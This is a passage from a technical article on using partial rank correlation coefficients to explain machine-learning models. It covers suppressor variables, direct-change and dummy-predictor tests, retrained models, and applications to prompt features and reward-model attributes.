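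Haufe and colleagues accept that developers, doctors and regulators need different information, which no single explanation can provide. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "important" means. The model gives older patients a lower risk than younger patients with the same blood pressure, but it is false to say that age is important for the disease. PRCC supports claims about the model rather than about patients, and its sign makes them easier to state precisely than an unsigned score does. The critics' rule is also harder to apply to real data, where, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, a suppressor usually has some slight association with the target, and it is unclear how much importance it should then have.

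A suppressor can also be a legally protected attribute, such as sex in a hiring model. Suppose a test underrates women by five points, and a model corrects for this by adding five points to women's scores. The PRCC of being a woman is positive, because the model rates a woman higher than a man with the same test score. If men and women are equally able, the bivariate rank correlation between being a woman and the output is zero, because neither group receives higher outputs overall. To judge whether the adjustment is fair, the regulator has to find out whether the test really underrates women, for example by comparing test scores with later job performance. The PRCC isn't enough, because it would also be positive if the test were accurate and the five points were an unearned advantage.

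## How to test whether the coefficients describe the model

A PRCC with a narrow interval can have the wrong sign, because the interval doesn't account for errors from incomplete adjustment. An analyst who can still run the model can check for this by comparing the coefficient with the model's behavior.

### Changing one input

The direct-change test proposed for a bill's chamber works for any predictor. The analyst raises the predictor by a fixed amount in every row, leaves the other columns unchanged, runs the model again and subtracts the old outputs from the new ones. The table shows the test's results for four functions from earlier sections. X and Z have a correlation of 0.8 in the first three and are independent in the last.

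| Model | PRCC of X | Average change when X rises by 1 | Rows whose output rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z − 0.5X | −0.92 | −0.5 | none |
| Z + W | +0.04 | 0 | none |
| Z + W − 0.01X | +0.02 | −0.01 | none |
| X·Z | 0 | 0 | half |

In the third line, the PRCC has the wrong sign and the direct change has the right one. In the last line, the average change is as uninformative as the PRCC, because rises and falls cancel. The Morris method originally had the same weakness. A revised version averages absolute changes so that they don't cancel, as van Stein, Raponi and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI*. For X·Z, the average absolute change is 0.80. An analyst who wants both direction and size should report the signed average, the absolute average and the share of rows in which the prediction rises.

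The result can depend on the size of the step. A decision tree that splits debt at $20,000 gives the same output for debts of $5,000 and $19,000, so adding $100 to every debt would change the output only for applicants just below the split. Larger steps cross more splits but produce rows less like the original data. When X and Z have a correlation of 0.8, 4.6% of the original rows have an X more than two standard deviations from its usual value for their Z. Adding 0.1 to X raises this share to 4.9%, and adding 1 raises it to 37%. If the sign changes between small and large steps, the model may behave differently in regions where it had little training data.

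Some altered rows are impossible. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. To avoid such rows, they replace a predictor's values in a way that keeps its relation to the other columns. For a lender's records, the method would work as follows:

1. Convert each column to normal scores, which are the values that a standard normal variable would have at the same ranks.
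2. Predict each applicant's score for debt from the scores for the other predictors.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among applicants and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to dollars.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the originals if the normal scores are jointly normal. They use these rows to calculate unsigned importance, but an analyst who wants a sign can check whether the output tends to rise for applicants whose debt rose and fall for those whose debt fell.

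Predictors linked by definition, such as debt and the ratio of debt to income, have to change together. Changing only one of two near-duplicate predictors can also hide their effect. Suppose a model scores applicants by the smaller of their declared and verified incomes, and the two agree in every row. Raising either one alone changes nothing, although raising both would raise the score. Lowering either one would change the score, so the analyst should test steps in both directions and also change related columns together.

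If all this is possible, PRCC is not needed to establish the direction of an effect. It was designed for simulations that could take hours per run, where one set of runs had to serve for every input. With 10,000 rows and 20 predictors, all the PRCCs together need 10,000 model runs. Changing each predictor once in every row brings the total to 210,000, which is practical for most trained models. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes that practitioners often analyse an emulator, a fast statistical substitute for a slow model, but can avoid the emulator's errors by analysing the model itself when it runs quickly. The linear regression on ranks behind PRCC is in effect a crude emulator. Its coefficients conveniently summarise many predictors at once, but they are the main evidence only when the analyst has stored outputs and no access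 to the model.

### Dummy predictors

An analyst who has only stored outputs can still add a dummy, a column that the model never received, and calculate its PRCC. If the dummy is independent of the real inputs, its PRCC shows how large a coefficient can become by chance. The independent dummy in Marino and colleagues' predator–prey analysis had a PRCC of 0.041. However, an independent dummy cannot detect influence from the real inputs that the adjustment failed to remove.

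A harder test uses a dummy that is related to the other predictors in the same way as a real one. Borgonovo and colleagues' shuffled column can serve as the dummy if the analyst keeps the original outputs and never passes the column to the model. They also use knockoffs, which are artificial columns designed to keep the correlations of the originals. A dummy for debt rises with income as debt does, but it adds no information about the score once income and the other predictors are known. Its PRCC, adjusted for the same predictors as debt's, should therefore be zero. In a large sample, any other value comes from incomplete adjustment.

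| Model | PRCC of X | PRCC of a stand-in for X |
|---|---|---|
| Z − 0.5X | −0.92 | +0.01 |
| Z + W − 0.01X | +0.02 | +0.04 |

In the first line, incomplete adjustment is far too small to explain the coefficient of X. In the second, X has a positive coefficient, but it is smaller than that of a column with no effect, which suggests that X has a negative effect. The comparison therefore corrects the sign given by PRCC alone, but distinguishing the two values reliably would take more than 20,000 rows.

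The test is reliable only if the stand-in reproduces how the original input varies with the other inputs. In the earlier example, the model favours middle-aged applicants and ignores working hours, but hours get a large PRCC because they also peak in middle age. A stand-in that matched only the correlations would be unrelated to age, so its coefficient would be near zero and falsely reassuring. The regression used to construct the stand-in therefore has to be flexible enough to reproduce the peak.

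Dummies also cannot detect effects that PRCC misses, such as a U shape. With many columns, some will look significant by chance. Among 40 independent dummies, about two would pass a test at the 5% level. For this reason, *A Comparison of Mechanisms Driving Lesion Outcomes* adjusts its p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction when it applies PRCC to 1,500 simulated lung tumours and 1,500 simulated tuberculosis lesions. The correction limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

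### Larger samples

To judge whether the leading predictors keep their order as the sample grows, Marino and colleagues use the top-down coefficient of concordance. Iman and Conover designed this measure of agreement between rankings to give more weight to the top places. Each predictor receives a Savage score. For k predictors, the one in place i scores

1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/k.

With four predictors, the scores are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. The coefficient for two rankings is the Pearson correlation of their scores. It is 0.48 if the first and second predictors swap ranks between samples, and 0.94 if the third and fourth do. Spearman's correlation is 0.80 in both cases.

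If two rankings of k predictors are unrelated and k is large, the coefficient multiplied by √(k − 1) approximately follows a standard normal distribution. This approximation is of little use for short lists. With four predictors, even perfect agreement gives only 1.73, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Marino and colleagues varied eight parameters in a model of HIV infection and say that, with those eight, the measure gives "only a trend". They tried samples of 100 to 1,000 rows, and by this measure, 200 appeared to be enough.

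An order can be stable and still be wrong. When Marino and colleagues sampled the HIV parameters on a logarithmic scale instead of the ordinary one, the measure again suggested 200 rows, but two of the three leading parameters were different. Newman and colleagues likewise found that choosing the input ranges was a crucial step. Larger samples also do not correct incomplete adjustment, as the Z + W example showed.

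The ranking uses absolute values, so the analyst has to check separately that the signs stay the same across samples. Samples with no rows in common also give a better comparison. If a sample of 1,000 rows includes all 500 rows of the previous one, their results will agree partly because the samples overlap. With a lender's records, the analyst can split the file in half at random and compare the halves.

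### Retrained models

Two models can be almost equally accurate but use a predictor in opposite directions. Suppose X and Z are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, and the outcome is 0.5X + 0.5Z plus noise with a variance of 1.

| Trained model | Mean squared error | Change when X rises by 1 | PRCC of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5Z + 0.5X | 1.00 | +0.5 | +1.00 |
| 1.2Z − 0.2X | 1.01 | −0.2 | −1.00 |

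Both PRCCs are correct, and no test on either model alone would reveal the disagreement. Such a disagreement could easily arise in practice, since a linear regression trained on 100 rows of these data would give X a negative coefficient about a quarter of the time.

Borgonovo and colleagues describe a response to the same problem for unsigned importance. The analyst reports the range of a predictor's importance across the Rashomon set, which contains all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. For PRCC, the analyst can report how often the coefficient is positive across retrained versions of the model. Using the same rows each time ensures that any differences come from the models.

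Retraining one kind of model may cover only a small part of the Rashomon set. For example, a regression that penalizes large coefficients tends to divide an effect evenly between near-duplicate features, so its coefficients might keep the same signs in every version even though other accurate models would have different ones. Training several kinds of model gives a better idea of how much the signs vary across the set.

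A disagreement in sign means different things for different questions. An auditor examining a lender's current model needs the coefficient's sign for that model, even if next year's version might reverse it. A researcher using the model to learn how debt relates to repayment should not rely on a sign that changes with the random seed.

### When the coefficients are likely to be right

A PRCC is likely to have the right sign if each column can meaningfully change while the others stay fixed and its effect on the output nearly always goes in one direction. The predictors should also be only weakly correlated, or the adjustment for the other predictors should be adequate. A low variance inflation factor alone does not guarantee adequate adjustment. The regression on ranks should also fit well, although a high R² alone is not enough.

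An analyst can test these conditions together by replacing the trained model with a formula whose signs are known. Borgonovo and colleagues compare importance measures on such a formula, a weighted sum of ten predictors, two of them correlated, with coefficients from 0 to 1.5. The analyst can apply a similar formula, with some negative and some zero coefficients, to the lender's own rows and check whether PRCC recovers the signs. If it doesn't, the method would be unreliable on these rows even for a simple model. If it does, that is only weak evidence that PRCC works for the trained model, which may contain curves and interactions that the formula lacks.

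### Text and images

When a model's input is text or an image rather than a table with columns such as debt and income, PRCC can include only summary features, such as the text's length or the image's brightness. It does not control for the rest of the input, so the coefficient for length can reflect anything that longer texts tend to contain.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, took 10,000 prompts that four language models had answered and averaged GPT-4's ratings of the four answers to each prompt. They then calculated partial rank correlations between this average and features of the prompt. One feature was the type-to-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. They also analysed 2,000 prompts from a dataset with human ratings.

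| Ratings | Rank correlation with type-to-token ratio | After adjusting for word count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.257 | +0.024 |
| Human | +0.150 | −0.017 |

The association between varied vocabulary and better answers almost disappears among prompts of similar length. Longer prompts repeat more words and received lower ratings from GPT-4. Applying the one-control formula to the GPT-4 results gives an implied rank correlation of about −0.92 between vocabulary variety and word count. The sign reversal in the human ratings means little, because −0.017 is less than one standard error from zero.

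The share of numerals kept its negative association with the ratings after the adjustment, weakening from −0.233 to −0.136 for GPT-4. This doesn't show that adding numbers to a prompt makes the answers worse, because prompts with many numerals may pose harder problems and the analysis did not control for difficulty. Several other features stayed negatively associated with GPT-4's ratings but not with the human ones. Zhang and colleagues call their findings observational and dependent on the dataset and the judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses unranked partial correlation to compare language models' ratings with human ones before and after adjusting for response length. It presents the comparison as a robustness check, not a causal analysis.

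Changing one feature directly is harder in text than in a table. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score responses and help train language models. They had a language model rewrite each response with one attribute changed, but the rewrites often changed other things. In one example, a film review full of typos began with a vowel and had a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Reber and colleagues therefore had the new version rewritten again to begin with a vowel. This second rewrite also had a reward of −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect of the first letter.

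For widely used reward models, comparing longer and shorter responses gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than this double rewriting did. Double rewriting assumes that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute.

Even a perfect rewriter has to add something to a text to make it longer. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pairs of texts in which the better one was usually longer, then judged new versions in which the lengths were reversed. If the share preferring the better text fell from 80% to 70%, then under a simple model, length shifted the share by five points in each comparison, half of the total fall. But *JudgmentBench* notes that this calculation cannot separate a bias towards length from a preference for quality, because longer texts may contain more useful analysis and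 the new versions may also differ in quality.

### Matching claims to results

| Result | Subject | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Positive bivariate rank correlation | The model on these data | Rows with more of the predictor tend to have higher outputs |
| Positive PRCC, well above its stand-ins | The model | The output probably tends to rise with the predictor when the others stay fixed |
| Raising the predictor raises the output in nearly every row | The model | This model responds positively to the predictor, for steps of this size and rows like these |
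| Raising it raises some outputs and lowers others | The model | The direction varies between rows, so one sign is not enough |
| Same sign in nearly all retrained versions | The model and its training data | Models trained this way on these data usually use the predictor in this direction |
| Any of the above, without causal assumptions | The world | None about what would happen if the predictor changed in reality |
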